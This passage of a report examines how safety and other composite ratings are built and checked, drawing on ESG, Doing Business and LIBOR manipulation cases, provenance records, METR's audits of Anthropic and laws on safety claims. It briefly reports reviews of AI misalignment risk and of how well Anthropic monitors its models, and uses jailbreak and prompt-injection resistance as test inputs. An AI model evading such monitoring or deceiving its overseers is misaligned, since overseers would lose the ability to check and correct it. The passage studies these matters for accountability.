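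Readers can also mistake missing evidence for a finding. In December 2025, according to Kulp, Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered the institute's survey. By July 2026, Meta had answered it and xAI hadn't. Between these editions, Meta rose two places and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Part of this movement could come from the change in which companies sent information, though their practices may have changed too. Someone who saw only the new ranks would attribute all of it to changes in safety.

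### When a rating is better than nothing

People who have no rating still have to choose, often on worse evidence. The Milbank Memorial Fund notes that patients often go to the hospitals where their doctors have admitting privileges, or rely on friends' experiences and reputation. Before Morningstar introduced its globe ratings, investors couldn't judge the sustainability of most funds without considerable effort. Data on the colleges in the alphabetical lists were available, but the rankings influenced applicants only when the magazine displayed them. A rater that publishes 37 indicators without a summary may be more careful than its rivals and still have no influence.

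Even a flawed rating can be informative. NEJM Clinician describes a test of the U.S. News ranking for heart care, which compared about 14,000 heart attack patients at the 50 top-ranked hospitals with 255,000 at unranked ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the 30-day death rate was lower at the ranked hospitals. This is compatible with Pope's finding that, among hospitals already on the list, mortality explained almost none of the variation in scores. A patient could learn something about survival from whether a hospital is on the list, even if the difference between 12th and 13th place meant very little.

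Ratings can also draw attention to a neglected subject. In *The Power of Attention*, Jin and Whalley found that including a public college in the U.S. News rankings raised its state funding per student by 3.4% to 6.8%. Their evidence suggests that attention, rather than new information, explains the increase. Something similar may be happening in AI. Tegmark told Axios that companies at first showed almost no interest in the institute's survey, but five of nine completed the latest one. He has an interest in saying that the index matters, but others can check the number of replies.

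People may still misuse a rating or ignore it. New York State has published death rates for heart bypass surgery since 1991, adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. Pope cites one study in which hospitals that the state flagged as significantly worse than average lost patients, while those it flagged as better gained none. Another found no change in market shares. If AI buyers behave like the patients in the first study, a short list of systems to avoid would influence them more than a detailed ranking of the best ones.

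## What went wrong with composite ratings in finance and development

When ratings affect where patients and money go, people have a reason to distort them. Finance and development have a much longer record of this than AI does, and some of the evidence comes from investigators who could read internal emails. The best-documented cases are the ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, the World Bank's Doing Business index and LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates.

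### Why ESG raters disagree

ESG raters collect hundreds of indicators about a company, from carbon emissions to board independence, and combine them into a score for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At that average, one rater's scores account for about 29% of the variation in another's. Different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

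To find the causes, the researchers worked in three steps:

1. They sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and gave each company a score from each rater in each category.
2. They used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave to each category. The estimated formulas reproduced the real ratings with an accuracy of 79% to 99%.
3. They used these formulas to divide the disagreement into three parts.

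| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Two raters count both, but one gives labour practices more weight | 6% |

If all six raters adopted the same weights, nearly all of the disagreement would remain. How much of it is attributed to scope depends on how broadly the categories are drawn. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, all of the disagreement would be about scope. But the results were similar with another organization's categories and with data from 2017.

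They also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Analysts may form an overall view of a company and let it influence scores that should be separate.

### Scores that changed afterwards

A rater can also change a score years after publishing it. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, studied Refinitiv ESG, a database that more than 1,500 academic articles had used or mentioned. They compared copies from September 2018 and September 2020. Both covered the same companies from 2011 to 2017, but the median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth of one copy were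 also in the top tenth of the other.

Refinitiv had announced part of this. In April 2020 it changed its method, for example by giving companies zero instead of 0.5 on certain measures they didn't report, and applied the new method to old years too. However, the researchers found other changes Refinitiv had not announced. Between two downloads six weeks apart in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in their raw data.

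The 2020 revision would have misled anyone who used the scores to test an investment strategy. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not later have higher stock returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have used the rewritten scores to earn those higher returns, because the scores didn't exist at the time.

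The researchers suspect a commercial motive, since investors pay for ESG ratings and prefer ones that seem to predict returns. A Refinitiv spokesperson denied that the company had made unannounced changes, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. Some of the pattern may also have innocent explanations. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, so a correction to one company's data can change its competitors' scores. A rule that penalizes companies for not reporting data could also create an accidental link with returns, if the companies that reported more happened to have better returns.

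The researchers could detect all this only because they had old copies. Refinitiv had assured users in March 2020 that it would not change scores more than three years old. In January 2021 it began selling an additional subscription to "point-in-time" data, which show what the scores were on a given date.

### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), known as the ESG Ratings Regulation, has applied since 2 July 2026. A company established in the EU that issues these ratings professionally now needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The main duties of an authorised rater are:

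- to publish its methods, its data sources, how it estimates missing data, and any use of AI in collecting data or rating
- to give separate environmental, social and governance scores, or else disclose the weights behind a combined one
- not to sell consulting, credit ratings or audits from the same legal entity
- to keep records for five years that make it possible to "replicate and fully understand" each rating
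- to warn a company at least two working days before rating it for the first time, so that it can point out factual errors.

The rater must also give customers and rated companies its policy for revising historical data, and its reasons when a change of method raises or lowers a rating. These duties directly address the problem at Refinitiv.

Requiring raters to disclose weights helps less, because weights cause only 6% of the disagreement. The duties to disclose data sources and estimates address the main cause more directly. But the public receives only an overview of these, while customers and rated companies get the details. Raters can also withhold trade secrets, so an ordinary reader still can't recompute a score.

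The regulation also requires methods to be rigorous and "capable of justification", yet it forbids authorities from interfering with their content. It isn't clear how ESMA will distinguish a method that lacks rigour from one it merely disagrees with.

Some raters have lighter duties or none. Non-profits are exempt if they publish ratings for non-commercial purposes and charge neither the companies nor the users. Small raters can register instead of seeking authorisation, and for up to three years they are exempt from the duties to keep records and to separate ratings from their other business. ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) includes several Italian and German firms that had registered this way by August 2026. A registered firm may therefore sell advice to companies it rates, though it must have policies to keep its business interests from affecting its ratings.

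Larger raters already in the market had until 2 November 2026 to apply. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) allows third parties to keep distributing these raters' ratings while ESMA decides on the applications. ESMA normally has 90 working days to decide once an application is complete, so some decisions may not come until spring 2027. The UK will follow, requiring authorisation from June 2028, according to *FCA introduces new regime for ESG rating providers* (Brearley, 2026).

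### Doing Business

From 2003, the World Bank's Doing Business report rated countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Bank staff studied laws and asked local experts about tasks such as registering a firm or paying taxes, then converted the answers into scores and a ranking. Governments lobbied hard over their places in the ranking.

Machen, Jones and colleagues at the law firm WilmerHale investigated the Doing Business index for the World Bank. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), describes how the Bank's staff changed the results. In October 2017, the final draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that the index did not reflect their reforms.

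Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to test adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but this would have helped other countries too.

In the end, a few team leaders looked for changes that they could defend and that would do the "least damage" to the rest of the data. They changed three entries, including the credit China received for a law on secured transactions, about which experts disagreed. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank returned to 78th.

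Any of these changes could have passed for an ordinary expert judgement. An outsider with the published data and the formula could have reproduced China's rank and found nothing wrong. Only a record of who changed the entries, when and why would have shown that the team made them after approving the report for printing.

The draft list of most improved countries for the 2020 edition ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. According to the investigators, Simeon Djankov, a director, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed its data, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on topics the index measured. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms and introduce a change of method early after learning it would lower the country's score.

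The people involved dispute much of this. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, reviewed the matter and kept her in her post. Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition and defended the decision on Azerbaijan as correct. Kim suggested aides might have misread a request for information as an instruction. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered illegitimate changes.

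The irregularities came to light because staff reported them internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The World Bank then paused the next edition and began a series of audits. WilmerHale's lawyers later collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 and interviewed more than three dozen people. Staff told the lawyers they had feared for their jobs. Some also had no written rule to cite, because the ban on announcing and applying a new method in the same year was only a custom. The economist Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair confirmed an earlier warning about how easily country rankings could be manipulated.

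The World Bank ended the Doing Business report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Machen and colleagues had recommended written procedures, approval from more than one manager for any change of method, independent audits, and giving outside researchers access to the underlying data. They had also suggested that nobody outside the team see the rankings until the report was final, which would have prevented most of the pressure over China.

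The Bank's successor report, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It publishes scores for ten topics and for three pillars (regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice), but no overall ranking. The Bank also releases the data and the tools to reproduce the scores. Readers can still average the three pillars to rank economies, but they are then choosing the weights themselves.

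### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) determined the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from one another. LIBOR was the average of these estimates, excluding the highest and lowest quarters.

Dropping the highest and lowest estimates only partly protects the average from a false one. Suppose eight banks honestly submit 2.90, 2.94, 2.98, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.08 and 3.10%. The middle four average 3.01%. If the bank at 3.04 submits 2.80 instead, the calculation discards the 2.80, but 2.94 moves into the middle four and the average falls to 2.985%. On derivatives worth $10 billion, that difference of 0.025 percentage points is worth $625,000 over three months.

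Banks submitted false figures for two reasons. Their traders profited from small movements in the rate and asked colleagues to adjust the figures. During the financial crisis, banks also submitted low figures because high ones would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the submissions with the cost of insuring the same banks' debts, and several looked too low. Regulators later found the traders' requests in emails and chat messages. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million, the first of many settlements.

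Dishonest Libor submissions were harder to prove than to spot, because a bank could honestly submit any of several figures. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader in the scandal, holding that the jury should have been free to decide whether the submissions were genuine.

The EU's response was the Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 (2016/1011). Its main duties concern:

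- **Input data.** The administrator, which calculates the benchmark, must use real transactions where these are available and appropriate, and must be able to verify its data.
- **Methodology.** The method must be rigorous and open to validation, including tests against past data where possible, and the administrator must publish its key elements.
- **Records.** The administrator must keep the input data for five years, together with its reasons for any use of discretion and for leaving out any data.

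The ESG Ratings Regulation later used almost the same words about records that make a result replicable. In the Doing Business case, a record of every use of discretion would have had to include the reasons for changing China's three entries.

### Whether the rules improved ratings

The ESG rules are five months old, and there is no evidence yet on whether they work. The European Commission has to evaluate them by January 2029 and report whether they have made ratings better and more reliable. That will be hard to judge. If the raters' scores converge, the scores may have become more accurate, or the raters may just have begun to copy one another's methods.

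Credit ratings allow a better test, because researchers can count defaults. After the financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made credit raters easier to sue and increased supervision of them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no gain in accuracy. Raters gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The raters seem to have protected themselves by being harsher. An AI safety rater with similar worries about liability might give every company the same low grade.

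Supervisors do catch some errors. *ESMA fines Moody's $2.45M over misreporting errors* (Hodge, 2026) reports a recent penalty from ESMA, which oversees credit raters in the EU. A fine like this may lead to more careful reporting, but it doesn't show that ratings have improved.

Better governance wasn't enough to fix LIBOR, because a duty to use real transactions can't help when there are almost none. Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that for one version of the rate, the banks on the panel had made only 15 relevant transactions in all of 2016. The last panel of banks for dollar LIBOR ended in June 2023, and markets moved to rates calculated from large numbers of actual overnight loans. These rates are much harder to manipulate, mostly because they measure something different from what LIBOR measured.

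The rules also have drawbacks. ESG raters must pay ESMA application and annual supervision fees, though small firms pay less, according to MLex's *EU ESG rating providers get new fees, penalty rules* (2026). Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* shows that the EU published some of the detailed rules only on 28 July 2026 and applied them retroactively from 2 July, so raters were subject to them before they could read the final text. The EU has already loosened its 2016 benchmark regulation, which since January 2026 has exempted most smaller benchmarks to reduce the burden on the firms that produce and use them.

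Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard ESG rating "would set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. Berg (2025) argues in *Aggregate Confusion* that standard rules for what companies disclose are helpful, but rules for how raters interpret the disclosures may hinder innovation. These arguments support the EU's decision not to prescribe rating methods, even though that decision limits what the EU's rules can achieve.

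### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

The comparison is strongest for self-reported inputs. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, but some banks submitted false rates for LIBOR when they stood to gain. An AI company's incentive to misreport is weaker for now, since no loan payment depends on its grade. But governments lobbied over their Doing Business ranks even though those ranks didn't trigger payments either. If public buyers began to require a minimum safety grade, the pressure on raters would grow.

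People disagree about what safety means, as they do about ESG performance, so AI raters will probably keep disagreeing even if they all publish their weights. The rater effect could also occur in AI ratings. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the first marks for three of the four dimensions, so that researcher's overall impression of a company could have influenced all three, although colleagues reviewed the marks.

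AI safety raters have similar conflicts of interest, such as SaferAI's work for G42 and Gray Swan's sales to AI developers. An AI law modelled on the ESG Ratings Regulation would bar authorised commercial raters from advising companies. But it would probably exempt SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which publish some of the most widely quoted grades, because they are non-profits.

The small number of AI companies weakens the comparison with ESG ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon could estimate dozens of weights because they had data on 924 companies. With only the twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the scores perfectly, so their method can't be used to work out how a secretive rater reached its grades. But a critic can read every mark given to a dozen companies and the evidence for it, which nobody could do for thousands of ESG ratings.

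AI products also change much faster. The EU requires ESG raters to review their methods at least once a year, and in that time a developer may replace its leading model more than once. Dated copies of old scores therefore matter even more to AI buyers than they did to Refinitiv's customers. A live leaderboard that overwrites its entries keeps no record of what a buyer saw in March, and the model may no longer be available to retest.

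Grades for a company's overall AI safety differ from credit ratings and LIBOR mainly because there is no settled outcome to check them against. Credit ratings can be compared with defaults, which happen every year, and LIBOR could be compared with the rates banks paid on real loans. A grade for preventing catastrophe may be tested only once, or never. ESG ratings also lack a settled outcome, which is one reason they disagree much more than credit ratings do. Narrower AI scores are easier to check. If a tester reports that a safeguard fails in 1.4% of attempts, others can repeat the attempts and count the failures.

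Agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are right, even when their ratings can be checked against a clear outcome. Before 2008, the leading credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to thousands of mortgage securities, many of which then collapsed around the same time.

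## What a checkable score must record and who can require it

Several raters can agree and still be wrong, so outsiders need a way to check how each one made its score. To allow this, each rater has to record every input and judgement and give someone access to the record. No law yet requires AI safety raters to do this, although consumer and AI laws put some similar duties on AI developers.

### A record for one invented score

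Suppose an imaginary firm, Northlight, gives an imaginary language model, Orin 3.1, a safety score of 79.5 out of 100. The score combines three inputs:

| Input | Value | Weight | Status | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | 92 | 0.5 | measured | Northlight's own test, 5 October 2026 |
| Protection of personal data | 85 | 0.3 | reported | developer's model card of 14 September, accessed 6 October |
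| Resistance to repeated jailbreaks | 40 | 0.2 | estimated | Northlight's inference from results for Orin 2, 8 October |

score = 0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 79.5

Northlight also records some facts about the score as a whole:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object rated | Orin 3.1, build of 28 September 2026, with the developer's default safety filter |
| Settings | temperature 0, no system prompt, 600 attacks with one attempt each |
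| Judge and rubric | a named version of a language model, rubric version 4, with 200 answers re-marked by people |
| Calculation | weighted arithmetic mean, scoring program version 2.3 |
| Uncertainty | plausible range of 74 to 85 |
| Conflicts of interest | the developer bought a security test from Northlight in 2025 |
| Corrections | none so far |

The record must include the exact build of the AI model because, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, a developer can change the weights, system prompt, filters or tools behind a hosted model and keep the same name. They ask testers to record the access date and the model's identifier, and to make a narrower claim if the developer doesn't provide such details.

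The status of each input shows where the uncertainty comes from. Of Northlight's 600 attacks, 48 succeeded, so the 92 has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, or 1.1 points in the composite score after weighting. The estimated 40 could plausibly be from 20 to 60, which could move the score by up to four points either way. The input with the smallest weight therefore causes most of the known uncertainty. If Northlight had left out that input and rescaled the other two weights, Orin would have scored 89.4. The true range for Orin's score is wider than 74 to 85, because the developer gave no margin of error for its input of 85.

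The dates help a reader catch a mistake. The developer's model card predates the build that Northlight tested by two weeks, and the 85 turns out to belong to Orin 3.0. If the figure for Orin 3.1 is 78, the score drops to 77.4. Northlight should then publish both scores, with the date and the reason for the change. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took this approach in May when it revised a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It kept both versions online and described the differences in an appendix.

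### Storing the links

A rater with thousands of inputs needs software that can follow the links between them. W3C's provenance standard, PROV, suits this purpose. Its data model, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, eds., 2013), has three core definitions, quoted in the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a document or a dataset. An activity, such as a test run, takes time and uses or changes entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

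PROV stores each link as a short statement with a fixed verb. These are some of the links for Orin's score:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| score, version 1.0 | wasGeneratedBy | October calculation |
| October calculation | used | the model card's figure of 85 |
| prompt injection result | wasGeneratedBy | test of 5 October |
| test of 5 October | used | Orin 3.1, build of 28 September |
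| test of 5 October | wasAssociatedWith | judge model |
| judge model | actedOnBehalfOf | Northlight |
| score, version 1.1 | wasDerivedFrom | score, version 1.0 |

When Northlight learns that the 85 is wrong, it can search for every calculation that used the figure and correct all the scores it affected. The link from the judge model to Northlight also shows that the firm is responsible for the judge's verdicts.

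PROV has no built-in distinction between measured, reported and estimated values, so a rater has to add those labels. The standard also can't prevent false entries. Northlight could label a guess "measured", and the links would look the same.

### Thirteen estimates or twenty-seven

Ulurmak and Kurban want evaluators to keep three records instead of merging everything into one safety score:

- a behavioural record of the tasks, attacks, number of attempts, judges, uncertainty, usefulness and over-refusal
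- a provenance record of exact versions or access dates, sources, conversions and estimated values
- an assurance record of who ran the evaluation, what access and conflicts of interest they had, and what outsiders can inspect.

The *EvalSafetyGap* survey audits ten models on six safety indicators. If a reader averages the six, Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.3 by 0.775 to 0.705. Nearly four fifths of that lead comes from the rating for auditability, or how well outsiders can check the developer's claims. The lead shrinks to about 0.02 if the reader averages only the four indicators of behaviour.

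The audit also shows how hard it is to label estimates clearly. It has 70 inputs, seven for each model. The table of scores marks 13 of them as estimated, while a separate table of sources labels 27 as estimated and another five as "mixed":

| Indicator | Marked as estimated beside the score | "Estimated" in the source table | "Mixed" in the source table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 0 | 5 |
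| Resistance to one attack attempt | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Resistance to 100 attempts | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Transparency | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditability | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 5 |

Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two sets of labels are "analytically distinct" because a composite can mix reported and estimated components. This explains why the five capability scores are marked as estimates in one table and labelled "mixed" in the other, but not why 19 inputs labelled as estimated in the source table are unmarked in the score table, such as GPT-5.3's 0.40 for resisting 100 attempts. The source table defines an estimate as an "indirect" value, so these 19 may have been converted from published figures. Readers can't confirm this because the paper doesn't include the unrounded inputs or show how each value was derived from its source.

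Some derived scores also lack the mark they should have. According to the table's caption, a dagger appears on any derived value that contains an estimated input. The behavioural averages for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 each contain two estimated inputs, but neither has a dagger.

Errors in estimated scores can change how models rank. Gemini 3's behavioural average is 0.695 and Llama 4's is 0.665. An error of just over 0.12 in either model's score for resisting 100 attempts could reverse their order, and the source table labels both of those scores as estimated. Ulurmak and Kurban say they can't report most of the usual checks on estimated data without the unrounded inputs. They refer to one check they did carry out, leaving out one model at a time, but the section they cite doesn't contain it.

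To their credit, they call the audit exploratory and warn against using it as a ranking. They also publish enough for a reader to recompute all ten behavioural averages and find these inconsistencies. A rater who published only the averages would have avoided this criticism, because readers could not have checked them.

### How far an outsider can check

Access to a score's record comes in several levels, and each exposes different errors:

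| Level of checking | What the checker gets | Example of an error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | procedure, formula and weights | a formula that lets good privacy excuse bad security |
| Open inputs | every value, with its source and status | a figure that belongs to an older model |
| Independent recomputation | data and code, or access to repeat the tests | an unreliable judge or faulty arithmetic |
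| Confidential audit | private documents, systems and staff | incidents that the company left out of its report |

SaferAI's published rationales reach the second level and, for its arithmetic, the third. A confidential audit goes deeper, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what such an audit can add. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument against the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence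 suggested, which readers could not have discovered by recomputing the public report's figures.

A second audit, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had similarly mixed findings. The reviewers used extensive private data to examine whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

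METR's terms varied widely between engagements. For its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. METR had the fullest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews.

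| Engagement in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | information from Anthropic and a few tests | to review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | to veto publication or redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment, November | interviews and internal data | to redact non-public information |

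An auditor's report should describe both the company's formal rights and how it used them, because the rights alone don't show how much it held back. Anthropic could have blocked the October review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

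*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't check Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that the company can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

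Anthropic has since given up some control. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), it announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Gyges is still right about authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR depends on an agreement with the company. But METR published conclusions that were uncomfortable for Anthropic, so an auditor without such powers can still give the public useful information, even if it can't make the company act on it.

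### Standards for reporting an evaluation

Several groups have drafted checklists that cover parts of this record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors each started from an earlier checklist and listed common shortcomings in reports, and outside specialists then reviewed the draft. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and zero for the rest.

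Adding up these points would produce another score, one that measures disclosure rather than safety. STREAM is more useful for listing the gaps in a report, which is roughly how *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it. That study checks three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard to find specific changes that would help readers and to learn which criteria are hard to meet. The developers wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps don't show that they broke a commitment to follow it.

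*Audit Cards* (2025) covers the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out and what access they had. The paper found no established standards for reporting these and offers a checklist for any type of assessment. METR's notes on independence and redactions already include much of this information, but in a different form each time, which makes its engagements harder to compare.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has broader, voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools. In January 2026, NIST also published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models.

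Shared file formats make it easier to follow such guidance. Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, saves a log of each test run, including the model, settings, answers and scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, is developing a common format called Every Eval Ever for results from different tools. These formats describe test runs, so a rater that combines test runs with company documents and experts' grades still has to record the weights and judgements itself.

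### Proving a result without publishing the test

Cryptography lets a rater prove some things about a test while keeping its questions private. The simplest method is to commit to the test in advance:

1. The rater adds some random characters to the test file and runs it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint.
2. The rater publishes the fingerprint before testing any models.
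3. Later, an auditor receives the file in confidence and recalculates the fingerprint.

If the rater has changed even one letter, the fingerprints won't match. The random characters stop outsiders from guessing questions and checking their guesses against the fingerprint.

A rater can also commit separately to each question, answer and verdict. The auditor then picks a random sample to inspect. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one of them is:

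1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Other methods can also keep the model private. In 2024, South and colleagues showed how to attach a zero-knowledge proof to an evaluation, which lets a reader verify that a particular model achieved a particular score without seeing its weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the test, so the method is hard to use on large models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed running the test inside secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. Users then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

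These methods prove that a rater ran a test as described. They can't show that the test was good, that its questions measured safety, or that the developer sells the same model the rater tested.

### Laws on safety claims

In the United States, the main legal pressure to document a safety score comes from consumer-protection law. A 1984 Federal Trade Commission policy requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In 2025 the commission applied this policy to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, the detector was only 53% accurate in a test on general text.

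States can act too. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate in two formats. The Texas Attorney General said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, and found after an investigation that the figures were "likely inaccurate".

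It takes a lot of evidence to support such a low rate. If a company finds no severe errors in n summaries, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ 3 / p

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours to check them. A machine judge would need its own validation, because a judge that missed half of the severe errors would make a rate twice as high look acceptable.

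Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty when it settled in September 2024. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, describes the settlement as the first to follow an investigation into the accuracy of marketed AI metrics, and names the statute as the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. If Pieces advertises a metric, the settlement requires it to explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. This is close to a legal duty to keep a provenance record, but it binds only Pieces. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes more broadly that states don't need new laws to regulate AI. However, a settlement sets no precedent, so another company could still contest the same duties in court.

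The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it evaluated the model and what it found, and to give this to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out and document adversarial testing. The public doesn't receive these files, so the arrangement resembles a confidential audit. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

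California's SB-53 requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

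### Whether any law covers the raters

None of these AI laws sets duties for an independent body that publishes safety scores. The EU AI Act regulates "notified bodies", which assess certain high-risk systems before sale and must be independent of the companies that make them. But a private leaderboard or certificate isn't such an assessment, and its publisher doesn't need permission. A commercial grade for how an AI company governs itself might count as an ESG rating under the EU's rules, though nobody seems to have tested this.

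General law applies unevenly to safety scores. A vendor that uses its own safety ranking to sell a security product is advertising, so it needs evidence for its factual claims. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a nutritional supplement company claimed that the publisher of a supposedly independent guide had secretly favoured a rival. A US appeals court let the false advertising claim go ahead, holding that the guide could count as commercial speech. An AI rater that hid payments it received from a developer would face a similar risk, which gives it a legal reason to fill in the conflict-of-interest field.

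Free speech law protects most other ratings. In 2005 another US appeals court rejected a charter airline's defamation claim over a research firm's poor safety rating, because the rating was ultimately the firm's subjective assessment of the data. The Future of Life Institute's C+ for Anthropic would probably get the same protection. A law that forced nonprofits to publish their reviewers' notes would be much harder to defend in an American court than one that required vendors to support their advertising. This caution is justified because a government that could penalize raters for "unsupported" grades could use that power against critics of companies it favours.

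Buyers such as hospitals and ministries don't need a new law to reject safety scores that come without their inputs, dates and conflicts of interest, or to write the same condition into contracts. Doing so would put pressure on commercial raters first, since their scores are worth little if buyers ignore them.

### The costs of keeping and opening a record

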